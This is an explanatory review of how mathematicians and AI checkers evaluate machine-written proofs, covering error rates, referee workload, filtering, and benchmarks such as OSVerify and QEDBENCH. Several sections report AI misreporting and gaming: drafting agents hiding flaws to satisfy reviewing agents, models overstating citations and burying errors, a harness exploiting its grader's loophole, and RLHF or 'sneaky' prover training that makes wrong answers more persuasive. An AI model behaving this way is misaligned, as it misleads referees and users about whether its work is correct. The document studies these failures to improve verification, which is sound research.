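| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |

An edge-case finding might be that a theorem stated for all whole numbers fails at 0, which the author never meant to include. If many of these findings are like this, human authors also often overlook cases, at least when they state their theorems.

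The older papers, most of them presumably written by people, are the better human baseline. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged a problem in almost two thirds of them and at least a minor error in 36%. This makes it less remarkable that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. MathArena's search looked only for counterexamples to main results, so it could not detect a broken proof of a true theorem. A full check of 11 prominent human papers might well find mistakes in most of them.

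The error rate in human-written papers varies a lot by field. For *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated error search on more than 65,000 arXiv papers and reported errors in 3.6% of a partial sample from geometric topology, 6.1% of papers in category theory and 11.4% in dynamical systems. A fair comparison of human and machine error rates would therefore have to match papers by field. *From Euler to Today* also reported errors in seven papers by Euler. Automated searches miss some errors. On MathErrataBench, GPT-6 Astra did best of 11 models and found 77.4% of the known errors.

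The rate of major errors in MathArena's study fell by three quarters in August and September. If the true rate had not changed, a fall at least this large would occur in samples of these sizes only about 2% of the time. Minor errors also fell, and with 22 cases instead of two, that fall is much less likely to be due to chance.

Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told him they do this, and more than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledge using AI. If he is right, the table exaggerates the improvement, because authors who check their drafts with a similar model remove the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol would have found but leave the ones it would have missed.

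He also suggests that some of the newer papers may be partly AI-generated, and that models may find it harder to spot errors in AI-generated arguments. That could contribute to the fall, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Suppose a quarter of the newer papers were machine-written, GPT-6.1 Sol found no major errors in any of them, and the rest kept the old rate. The reported rate would then be about 4.5%. For it to fall to 1.5%, three quarters of the papers would have to be machine-written. Huang and colleagues flagged 17.6% of the proofs in mathematics papers from August 2026 as machine-written. Their program catches only about 40% of proofs by the newest models, but even if it caught only that share in August, the true figure would be about 44%. Models can also find some of the errors in machine-written papers, as OSVerify's results on the 11 preprints show.

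A third possibility is that machine-written theorems are false less often. The published totals aren't enough to tell the three explanations apart, but dividing the 137 papers by how their authors used AI would help. If checking explains the fall, papers that people wrote and a model checked should have few errors too.

### Euclid's propositions, proved again

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine proofs of the same statements, which neither collection does. It covers all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using Thomas Heath's English translation as the human version. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the postulates, definitions and earlier propositions it could cite, but not the human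 proof. It had to record everything it cited.

An AI judge then compared each proof with Heath's, looking for missing cases, unsupported claims, circular citations and invalid inferences. A separate check tested for contradictions in the geometry, such as a point in two places at once. Two of the researchers reviewed every error flagged in the Opus proofs.

| Comparison with Heath's proof | Opus 4.6 (1,395 proofs) | Fable 5.1 (465) | GPT-6 Astra (465) |
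| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical citations | 64 | 28 | 9 |
| Same route in more or less detail | 934 | 403 | 295 |
| Different valid route | 371 | 34 | 161 |
| Error | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The judge flagged 29 Opus proofs, but three of them were correct. All three were proofs of Propositions 9.9 and 9.10, which concern only square numbers. Heath's text also treats cubes, and the judge counted their absence as a missing case. A referee who knows a standard proof could make the same mistake with any argument that departs from it.

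Opus then retried the 26 failed proofs with a summary of the error to avoid, but still without Heath's proof, and succeeded every time. It had already proved every proposition in at least one of the three runs. The errors were therefore lapses on theorems the model could prove, though a gap in a research proof can be much harder to fill. They occurred mostly in harder propositions, for which Heath's proofs averaged 755 words, compared with 314 for the whole book.

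The 1.9% error rate for Opus probably slightly underestimates the true rate. The AI judge was told to presume that proofs were valid, and apart from the flagged proofs, the experts read only 18 of the 371 that took a different route. They found no errors in those 18, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the group could still contain errors. The error rates of zero for the newer models come from the AI judge alone. Nobody graded Heath's proofs, so the study gives no human error rate for comparison.

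Li and colleagues provide good evidence that the models choose their citations differently from Heath. They measured the overlap between two proofs as the number of citations the proofs share divided by the number of distinct citations in both. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the overlap is two out of four, or 0.5. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average overlap of about 0.68, but an Opus proof and Heath's had only about 0.37.

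The models relied on first principles more often than Heath did. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. For Proposition 5.18, the human proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion. Part of the gap exists because the models listed definitions that Heath uses without mentioning, but they also cited earlier theorems than he did. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

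### Which differences have evidence behind them

Referees have the most direct evidence about where the gaps occur. Abouzaid and colleagues found that machine proofs gloss over the hardest steps. This finding rests on the judgment of experts who had studied the proofs closely, but nobody has counted such gaps in human and machine proofs of the same theorems.

There is also reasonable evidence that machines and humans make different errors when citing results. First Proof's referees often found claims in machine proofs credited to papers that don't contain them, while the human errors in MathErrataBench include many cases where a proof uses a result whose conditions aren't met. Machine proofs contain both kinds of error. No study has audited human and machine references in the same way, so it is unknown how much more often machines get citations wrong.

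Other supposed differences have much less support. *K2-Horizon* says that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental problem that takes an expert a long time to find. This is plausible, but *K2-Horizon* gives no measurements of how long experts take. Li and colleagues expect proofs that refer back to distant results to be harder to read, but they did not test this with readers.

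The common complaint that machine proofs are long-winded is true of some models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) had a strong model shorten correct proofs as far as it could without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were the most concise. The paper compared models only with one another. In the Euclid study, Fable averaged 702 words a proof and GPT-6 Astra 375, compared with Heath's 314.

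A measurable difference in style may have little to do with the reasoning. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) compared formal proofs by people and by AI systems, and found that comparing the text of the proofs mostly picks up the names used in them.

### The experiment nobody has run

To find out whether machine proofs are harder to referee than human proofs, researchers would need proofs of both kinds for the same theorems, matched for length, and referees who don't know which is which. The researchers would record how long the referees took, what verdicts they reached, and where they found any errors.

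The human and model proofs should both be first drafts, because a published human proof has already been corrected. Both groups should include wrong proofs. MathErrataBench could supply human proofs with known errors, and models could then try to prove the same theorems, if their training ended before the corrections appeared. Independent experts, or Lean where practical, would have to establish which proofs were wrong before referees reviewed them, so that the errors referees missed could be counted.

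No referee should see both the human and the machine proof of a theorem, since reading one makes the other easier. All the proofs should have the same typesetting, and referees should guess at the end who wrote each one, to test whether the blinding worked. Matching proofs for length is difficult because a model told to write exactly two pages may leave out steps it would otherwise include, and two proofs of equal length can contain very different amounts of padding. One solution is to run the comparison twice, once with a set length and once without.

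*SnapJudge* comes closest to this design. Huang and colleagues removed proofs from arXiv papers written before ChatGPT existed, then gave a model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing proof at roughly a set length. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the validity of each proof in 1,100 of these pairs, under instructions not to guess who had written it. This was done to test whether their detectors were only picking up errors, which they weren't, so the study didn't use human referees or measure reading time. GPT-5.6 Sol is also an imperfect substitute for a referee. In a separate test with a more detailed prompt, it rated 12 of 17 flawed proofs and 2 of 13 sound ones as having a substantial problem.

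Two older studies used human readers to answer different questions. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) reports that o1-preview's answers would have passed the course comfortably and GPT-4o's would have narrowly failed. In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), Ganesalingam and Gowers showed blog readers three solutions to each problem, written by a program, an undergraduate and a PhD student, and asked them to identify the program's. A fair number of readers chose wrongly, though perhaps not the experienced mathematicians.

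The referee time required may explain why nobody has done the full experiment. Suppose referees miss 10% of fatal errors in human proofs and 20% in machine proofs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 readings of flawed proofs in each group. At five hours a reading, that is 2,000 hours, roughly four times what First Proof's referees had over their two days in June, not counting the correct proofs that would have to be mixed in. A difference in reading time would take fewer readings to detect. If times typically vary by about half their average, about 63 readings in each group would be enough to show that one kind of proof takes 25% longer.

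## Why a wrong machine proof may be harder to catch

There is no direct comparison of how many errors referees miss in machine proofs and in human ones. The evidence that they miss more in machine proofs consists of arguments about how people read and how developers train and filter models, and experiments with tasks much simpler than research proofs.

### When good writing stops being informative

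In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought that AI systems had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems in First Proof's February round, but said they had also written "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". According to the article, the garbage is hard to recognise because models cite a published result as though it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Litt said that "the models are not very honest", whereas students make errors without trying to.

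Training could produce both habits without any intent to deceive. If a grader rejects proofs with obvious gaps but seldom looks up references, a model scores better by covering a gap with an overstated citation than by leaving it open.

Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, told the magazine that some of the mistakes were ones no human who understood the words would make. A referee is unlikely to look for such a mistake, because no colleague would make it, but should recognise it at once on reading the line. It is therefore dangerous mainly in a passage the referee skips. Klowden and Tao give the example of an argument that looks flawless but asserts that all odd numbers are prime.

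Referees decide what to skip partly from the quality of the writing, which helps only if right proofs tend to be better written than wrong ones. Suppose half of the proofs a referee receives are right, and people write up 90% of the right ones well but only 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proofs, 45 are well written and right, and 15 are well written and wrong, so a well-written proof is right three times out of four. Now suppose a model writes up 95% of its proofs well whether or not they are right. A well-written proof is then right only half the time, no more often than a badly written one.

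A referee who doesn't know that a machine wrote the proof will trust it too much and miss more errors, while one who knows can ignore the writing but must spend longer on the mathematics. Because the loss can appear as either missed errors or extra time, a study that measured only one could fail to detect it.

Professional-looking text now takes almost no effort to produce. *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, from the research institute Data & Society, describes someone asking a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced a complete paper with figures and references but no technical content. A referee would notice this quickly, but proofs by stronger models contain real mathematics, so their polish is harder to discount. *AI co-mathematician* reports that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with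 rigour. The system it describes therefore labels its output a working document and adds margin notes on where claims came from and which ones the reviewing agents still dispute.

Poor writing has become less informative too. Some of ProofCouncil's correct solutions in First Proof's third round, in October, had negative scores for exposition.

Klowden and Tao also warn of "odorless" proofs, which resemble good human proofs and may even pass formal verification, but give the reader little insight. They worry more about this lack of insight, even in valid proofs, than about hidden errors, but it also makes a referee's work harder. When a proof has a clear strategy and resembles arguments that have worked before, a reader can expect to fix a wrong sign without changing the plan. When the strategy isn't visible, the referee has to reconstruct one before deciding whether an error can be repaired.

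Machine proofs do offer at least one new cue. First Proof's June referees often found that the proofs glossed over the hardest steps, so a referee can start with the hardest step and check whether the proof argues for it. But identifying that step takes knowledge of the field. The cue may also stop working, because developers can train a model to write more at hard steps. The extra text helps readers only if it is correct.

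A reader who finds a step with too little detail can also ask a model to expand it. Klowden and Tao expect calls to a language model to replace phrases such as "by standard arguments". The model would write out a justification for people and for a proof-checking program. This is much quicker than asking the author. The expansion should settle the matter if the step is true and routine, but if the step is false, the model may write another fluent argument with the gap somewhere else, leaving the referee with more text to check. A justification that Lean accepts avoids this problem, as long as the formal version of the step has the same meaning.

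### The reverse centaur argument

Another worry is about attention. Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that machine proofs are harder to check than human ones, and that human checking therefore can't give them proper mathematical justification. They borrow two terms from the writer Cory Doctorow. In a centaur, a person does the thinking and a machine assists, as when a chess grandmaster trains with an engine. In a reverse centaur, the machine does the main work and the person watches for mistakes, as when a driver supervises a car's autopilot.

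Tanswell and Berg start from the premise that people are bad at staying alert for rare errors. Mathematicians can still review human papers by checking the overall idea and whether the methods suit the problem, because human authors write in good faith and seldom go wrong in routine passages. With a language model, they say, reviewers can't rely on good faith, and errors can be anywhere, including in standard phrases that no competent mathematician would get wrong. The model's wrong passages also sound as authoritative as its right ones, because training makes all of its text resemble human mathematics. Greater reliability makes the problem worse, since readers who rarely find an error pay less attention.

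The claim that errors can be anywhere is weaker now than in 2025, when Tanswell and Berg wrote, relying largely on assessments of erratic earlier models such as GPT-4. By 2026, Kong and colleagues found almost no calculation errors in GPT-5.5's failed proofs, and First Proof's referees were finding gaps mostly at the hard steps. A referee of a current machine proof therefore has some idea where to look, although there are exceptions, such as the sign error that invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts.

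It is also unclear how much referees depend on skipping. Tanswell and Berg acknowledge in a footnote that some eye-tracking studies suggest mathematicians read proofs line by line. If they do, it matters less to them that skipping becomes unsafe. Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that they do skip, at least when reading whole papers. Tanswell and Berg also concede, in another footnote, that the claim that people are bad at detecting errors in proofs is too general to test directly.

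Good faith matters less in mathematics than in most kinds of testimony, because a referee can check whether one line follows from another without knowing the author's motives. It still matters for the lines the referee accepts without checking.

Greater reliability may make a given error harder to catch, but fewer errors may still get through overall. Suppose a model improves so that 3% of its proofs are wrong instead of 30%, and bored referees now miss half of the wrong ones instead of a tenth. Each wrong proof is five times as likely to get past referees, but the share of all proofs that are wrong and get past them falls from 3% to 1.5%. Referees already check established authors less for a similar reason, because their papers are usually correct.

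Tanswell and Berg raise a philosophical problem about rules. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have learned a concept that agrees with ours in every case so far but differs in a later one. In their extreme example, a model treats 2 + 2 as 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it treats it as 5. This is a good reason not to accept a proof merely because the model has been right before, but a much weaker reason to distrust a proof that someone has read, because the reader can see the wrong sum. A more realistic danger is a proof that uses a term in a slightly unusual sense throughout, so that every line is consistent with the others.

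A model can translate the proof into a formal language for a program to check, but Tanswell and Berg argue that a rejection may reflect only a bad translation, and that an acceptance may be for a trivial or altered theorem. They are right about rejections, since an audit by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found many apparently sound steps among those that Lean had rejected. Acceptances are safer than Tanswell and Berg suggest, because a reader only has to check the formal statement, its definitions and the axioms the proof uses. The formal proof doesn't have to follow the informal one to show that the theorem is true.

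The reverse centaur argument gives some reason to expect that referees who read selectively will catch a smaller share of wrong machine proofs than of wrong human ones. A careful expert may still be able to check a machine proof, and Tanswell and Berg accept that a single mathematician should be able to read and understand one of moderate length. They doubt that this will work for proofs "of any considerable complexity", but there is little evidence either way.

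### What a filter leaves behind

Most machine proofs that reach a referee have already passed some check, by the harness that produced them or the person who submits them. Any remaining errors are ones the check missed, and a referee may miss them too.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a model writes 100 drafts, of which 30 are correct, 60 have visible errors and 10 have hidden ones. A filter passes every correct draft and catches 95% of the visible errors but only 20% of the hidden ones. A referee with the same strengths and weaknesses then reads the drafts that pass.

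| | All drafts | Left after the filter | Accepted by the referee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Visible error | 60 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Hidden error | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Share wrong | 70% | 27% | 18% |

The filter leaves 41 drafts, 11 of them wrong, and eight of the 11 have hidden errors. If the referee read all 100 drafts, they would catch 59 of the 70 wrong ones (84%). If the same referee reads only the 41 remaining drafts, they catch on average 4.45 of the 11 wrong ones (40%). The referee is just as careful, but the catch rate falls because the filter has already removed most of the easy cases.

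The filter still improves the outcome. It reduces the number of drafts the referee reads from 100 to 41, and the number of wrong ones the referee accepts from 11 to six or seven. Anyone who measured only the catch rate would conclude that the filter had made things worse.

The filter has a smaller effect on the referee's time. If a draft with a visible error takes half an hour to reject and any other draft takes eight hours to read, the 100 unfiltered drafts take 350 hours and the 41 filtered ones take about 306. The total falls by only 13% because the filter mostly removes drafts that the referee could have rejected quickly. The average time per draft rises from 3.5 hours to about 7.5. Referees could therefore find machine proofs harder to review even as the proofs become more reliable.

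These results depend on how similar the filter and the referee are. If the referee missed exactly the errors the filter missed, the referee would catch none of the wrong drafts that passed the filter. A referee who could catch 70% of hidden errors would still catch 77% of the wrong drafts after filtering, down from 91% before. Only OSVerify caught the error in the early draft of the Manin constant proof, which suggests that people and models share some weaknesses and that a differently built checker can help.

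The difficulty of the problem matters even more. If the filter and the ten hidden errors stay the same, but only three of the 100 drafts are right and 87 have visible errors, about 15 drafts pass and about 80% of those are wrong. The filter works as well as before, but few of the drafts are correct. This may be why most of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed even after an AI verifier had selected them.

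### Revising until the reviewer is satisfied

The filter in the example only chooses between finished drafts. Many harnesses also have the model revise its draft to address the reviewer's objections, which corrects some errors but can hide others.

*AI co-mathematician* reports that its drafting agents sometimes hide a flaw in this way, and calls this reviewer-pleasing bias. It describes the bias as relatively rare but gives no figure. The system keeps the same reviewing agents from one round to the next, so the drafts can adapt to them. The opposite failure also occurs, when the reviewers keep objecting and the revisions drift into increasingly invented reasoning. Users have learnt to recognise that state and to trust the output less, which is much harder to do when all the reviewers have approved.

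The problem was common in an earlier harness by Huang and Yang. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that on 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, this harness produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks in five separate calls. A second grader, which had a human solution for comparison, judged most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the failure to a loophole in the instructions for the harness's own grader, so the figure reflects the flaws of one badly designed grader more than those of harnesses in general.

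They also offer a more general explanation. A model grading a proof can often tell that there is a gap, but it can't tell how serious the gap is unless it can solve the problem itself. After several rounds of revision, the remaining flaw looks minor, and the model accepts the proof. Human referees face the same difficulty with problems they couldn't have solved.

To avoid this, their own harness picks out a statement that a stalled proof depends on and removes everything around it. Fresh copies of the model then try to prove the statement and, separately, its negation. In the false proof about 2^n + 1, the statement would be that if n divides 2^n + 1, the order of 2 modulo every prime factor of n is 1 or 2. Anyone trying to prove the negation would look for a prime modulo which 2 has a larger order, and would soon find 19, which leads to the counterexample 171. A referee can do the same by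 hand, and it is a good habit when a proof reads smoothly.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the harness scored 87.6% on the 30 problems, at about $9 per problem. With Claude Opus 4.6 it scored 85.7%, compared with 23.8% for a single call to the model. An automatic grader marked these runs using reference solutions. The harness may do worse on research problems. Dang and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, call it Momus, and a Princeton entry of that name passed only one of ten problems in First Proof's June round, although a software fault caused some of its failures.

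A proof with an admitted gap can be more useful than one that reads smoothly. When the mathematician Marc Lackenby tried *AI co-mathematician* on an open question about finite groups, it returned a proof that one of its reviewing agents had marked as wrong. Lackenby saw a clever strategy in it, read the reviewer's criticism and realised how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete and correct proof. If the system had instead revised the first proof until its agents stopped objecting, the revisions might have hidden the gap from him.

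Kevin Buzzard described to Live Science a back-and-forth in which Lean, a formal checker, identifies errors and the model tries to correct them. The model can still prove the wrong statement, but persuasive wording can't make Lean accept a bad step.

### Experiments on persuasive and checkable answers

Selection and revision work on finished text, but training might make even the model's first drafts more convincing without making them more correct. Researchers have tested this since 2024, but on reading questions, short programs and school arithmetic instead of research proofs.

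Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved a larger share of the wrong answers. In the reading task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

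The researchers rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests for each programming problem. After training, wrong programs contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for, were harder to read, and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. These changes resemble what mathematicians say about machine proofs. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often.

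These numbers are now much weaker evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Training on human approval does create an incentive to mislead, which they don't dispute, but the experiment is poor evidence of how large its effect is. Even without the bugs, evaluators given three minutes would be a poor guide to how a referee with a day would perform.

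*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence of a related effect. RLHF raised the share of a model's answers that got the top rating to more than 80%. In one test, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). The test didn't involve proofs, where unverified claims are easier to identify, at least for someone who checks every step.

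Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's solutions harder to check, even without any pressure to persuade, because it doesn't reward clear writing. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

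Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model as a verifier. The large model alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that did. The verifier was trained on solutions from both roles. Over several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the model's solutions from before training, and more of them were correct.

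The sneaky solutions also changed, from having several obvious mistakes to being mostly sound with a single local flaw, and people caught fewer of the later ones. The drop in detection comes from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is only suggestive. But a referee checking a strong model's failed proof has to deal with the same kind of argument, mostly sound with one bad step.

When the verifier was as large as the model writing the solutions, training produced strong performance but poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a harness that uses the same model to write and review is more worrying than one that uses a different model to review.

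Checkable solutions were less accurate, at about 60% compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. On school arithmetic, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both scored 22.3%. The translations became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

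The translator's version counted as faithful if it reached the same final answer as the original, even if the argument changed. That does no harm when only the answer matters, but the referee of a proof is reviewing the argument. A translator for research proofs would have to preserve the gaps as well as the sound steps. If it smoothed over a gap to make the text easier to read, the referee would be worse off than with the original.

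## Tests of AI systems as proof checkers

A language model might do part of the work of judging a machine-written proof, which can take experts hours. An AI checker is a language model, or a harness built around one, that reads an informal proof and accepts or rejects it. Researchers test checkers on proofs that experts have already marked. Most of the published tests used models from 2025, and current models would probably score higher. The tests are therefore more useful for comparing methods and seeing which errors checkers miss than for measuring how well current models perform.

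### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A checker's catch rate is the share of wrong proofs it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct proofs it rejects. Neither rate is enough alone, because a checker can catch every error by rejecting every proof, or avoid all false alarms by accepting every proof. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when correct proofs are rare. If five of 100 attempts at an open problem are correct, a checker that rejects all 100 is 95% accurate even though it rejects all five correct proofs.

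Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on false alarms and compare the catch rates that checkers achieve within it. They also give a formula for the reading left to experts. If a fraction p of the proofs is correct, then for every correct proof that the checker accepts, an expert reads on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − catch rate) / (p(1 − false alarm rate))

proofs. When one proof in ten is correct, an expert without a checker reads ten proofs for each correct one. A checker with a 60% catch rate and 5% false alarms reduces this to 4.8, and one with a 90% catch rate to 1.9.

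### Credit for looking complete

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 machine-written olympiad and Putnam solutions from 0 to 7. They called the set ProofBench and used it to design an AI grader, ProofGrader, which runs OpenAI's o3 five times with a correct solution and a marking scheme, then combines the scores. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. They were more than a point too high on 10.8% of the solutions and more than a point too low on 12.2%.

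The researchers then read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs were off by two or more points. ProofGrader sometimes gave high marks to a solution because its layout matched the marking scheme, with the expected sections and lemmas, even though the central claim was false. It also treated fatal gaps as minor omissions. One proof depended entirely on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. Counterexamples show that the expression can be negative, but ProofGrader tended to treat such claims as true but unjustified. In a contest, this mistake makes a score wrong by a few points, but a referee who made it would ask for one more line of explanation and then accept a false proof.

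ProofGrader was too harsh for different reasons. It marked down solutions that contained a false start before a valid proof, and in one geometry solution it treated a mislabelled point as undermining everything after it.

A referee of a new theorem has no marking scheme, and o3 graded less accurately without one. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3 overscored the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average when it had neither a scheme nor a reference solution. It gave one Putnam solution full marks, but only one point when it had both aids and identified an inequality that fails for some values. Overscoring was also common on problems that o3 could not solve itself. A solution alone reduced its average error from 1.68 points to 1.33, and a scheme alone reduced it to 1.07. Dekoninck and colleagues found that an official solution hardly changed GPT-5's accuracy. The results may differ because they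 asked for pass or fail verdicts, and because a solution helped o3 less than a scheme did.

AI judges were similarly lenient with university-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with 48 human experts. The judges passed between 38.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 74.8% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the proofs the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 raised the most false alarms, on 12.3% of the sound proofs, and still passed 39.6% of the flawed ones. The judges were also inconsistent across subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, while DeepSeek-V3 scored complex analysis proofs 0.14 lower.

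The judges gave full or partial marks to some solutions with errors that would worry a referee. One proof had to show that a map φ leaves every rational number q unchanged, but it assumed φ(q) = q. All seven judges gave it full marks. Another proved a theorem about all graphs only for finite ones, an error of overclaimed generality, and almost every judge gave it full marks. GPT-5.2 Pro listed the finite graph in its explanation as part of the "appropriate framework". A third solution restated the theorem, stated a plan to prove both directions, and broke off mid-word. Five judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave it 0.75, although it wrote in its explanation that the text contained no proof.

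The test may make the judges look somewhat worse than they are, because they had to give a score before explaining it. The pass mark was also 0.9, so a judge that gave 0.9 to a proof the expert had marked 0.75 for one small slip was counted as passing a flawed proof. Neither point excuses giving full marks to a circular argument.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could judge every step of a solution. Experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 machine-written solutions, and marked a step wrong if it was false, lacked support or depended on an earlier mistake. Weak checkers called nearly every step correct. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones.

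GPT-5 was the best of the 29 checkers at judging whole solutions. The average of its catch rate and its acceptance rate for correct solutions was 89.7%, but this fell to 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. A checker can therefore be right to reject a proof but misplace the error. A referee who checked the flagged step, found it sound and dismissed the warning would accept a wrong proof.

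The experts' labels contain mistakes too. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 solutions that the experts had marked as fully correct and concluded that five were wrong. One relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. Another claimed that when a rectangle is divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A wide rectangle on top of two narrow ones is a counterexample, because the cut between the narrow ones stops partway up.

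### How OSVerify works

OSVerify divides its work between a proposer and a validator, on the idea that a particular error is easier to confirm than to find.

The proposer splits the proof in two at a suitable point and then splits each half again, unless a piece is already short enough. Including the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping passages. For each passage, the proposer receives the problem, the full proof and an instruction to concentrate on that passage, and it lists errors that might invalidate the proof. Many of these are harmless or imaginary, because the proposer is designed to miss as few errors as possible.

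The validator receives the problem, the full proof and a single proposed error. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial, where substantial means the error invalidates the proof. OSVerify repeats this 16 times for each proposed error and records the share of answers that are "substantial". The proof's score is the highest share for any proposed error, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold so that OSVerify rejects at most a set percentage of correct proofs.

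For the false proof about 2^n + 1, the proposer might object that the proof skips n = 1 and that its argument about the smallest prime factor doesn't carry over to larger ones. Suppose the validator rates the first objection as substantial in 1 of 16 tries and the second in 15 of 16. The proof's score is then 15/16, and adding more trivial objections would not change it.

The researchers compared OSVerify with a single judge, which reads the whole proof once, and with voting, which runs that judge 16 times and rejects the proof if enough of the runs reject it. They used two weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to simulate checking proofs of problems too hard for the checker to solve. None of the checkers had a reference solution. The test sets were Putnam100, with 58 wrong and 50 correct solutions to Putnam problems; Hard2Verify, with 163 wrong and 37 correct solutions after the relabelling;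 and FirstProof-Eval, with 59 wrong and 35 correct solutions to problems from the first two rounds of First Proof. The table gives the percentage of wrong solutions each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
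| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, single judge | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means that the method could stay within the limit only by passing every proof. On the research problems, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b passed 42% of the wrong proofs, about a third fewer than voting did. If one research proof in ten were correct, about four of every five proofs it passed on to an expert would be wrong.

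Adding votes did not close the gap. With gpt-oss-120b, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the catch rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model objects to a proof, but they don't make the model better at finding errors.

The scores are approximate, because with 35 correct proofs a 5% limit allows only one false alarm, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. When they instead chose the threshold on 100 other correct Putnam solutions, OSVerify still performed well, catching 45 of the 58 wrong solutions in Putnam100 and rejecting two of the 50 correct ones. Voting caught none, because at least two of the 100 other correct solutions received 16 rejections out of 16, which left no usable threshold.

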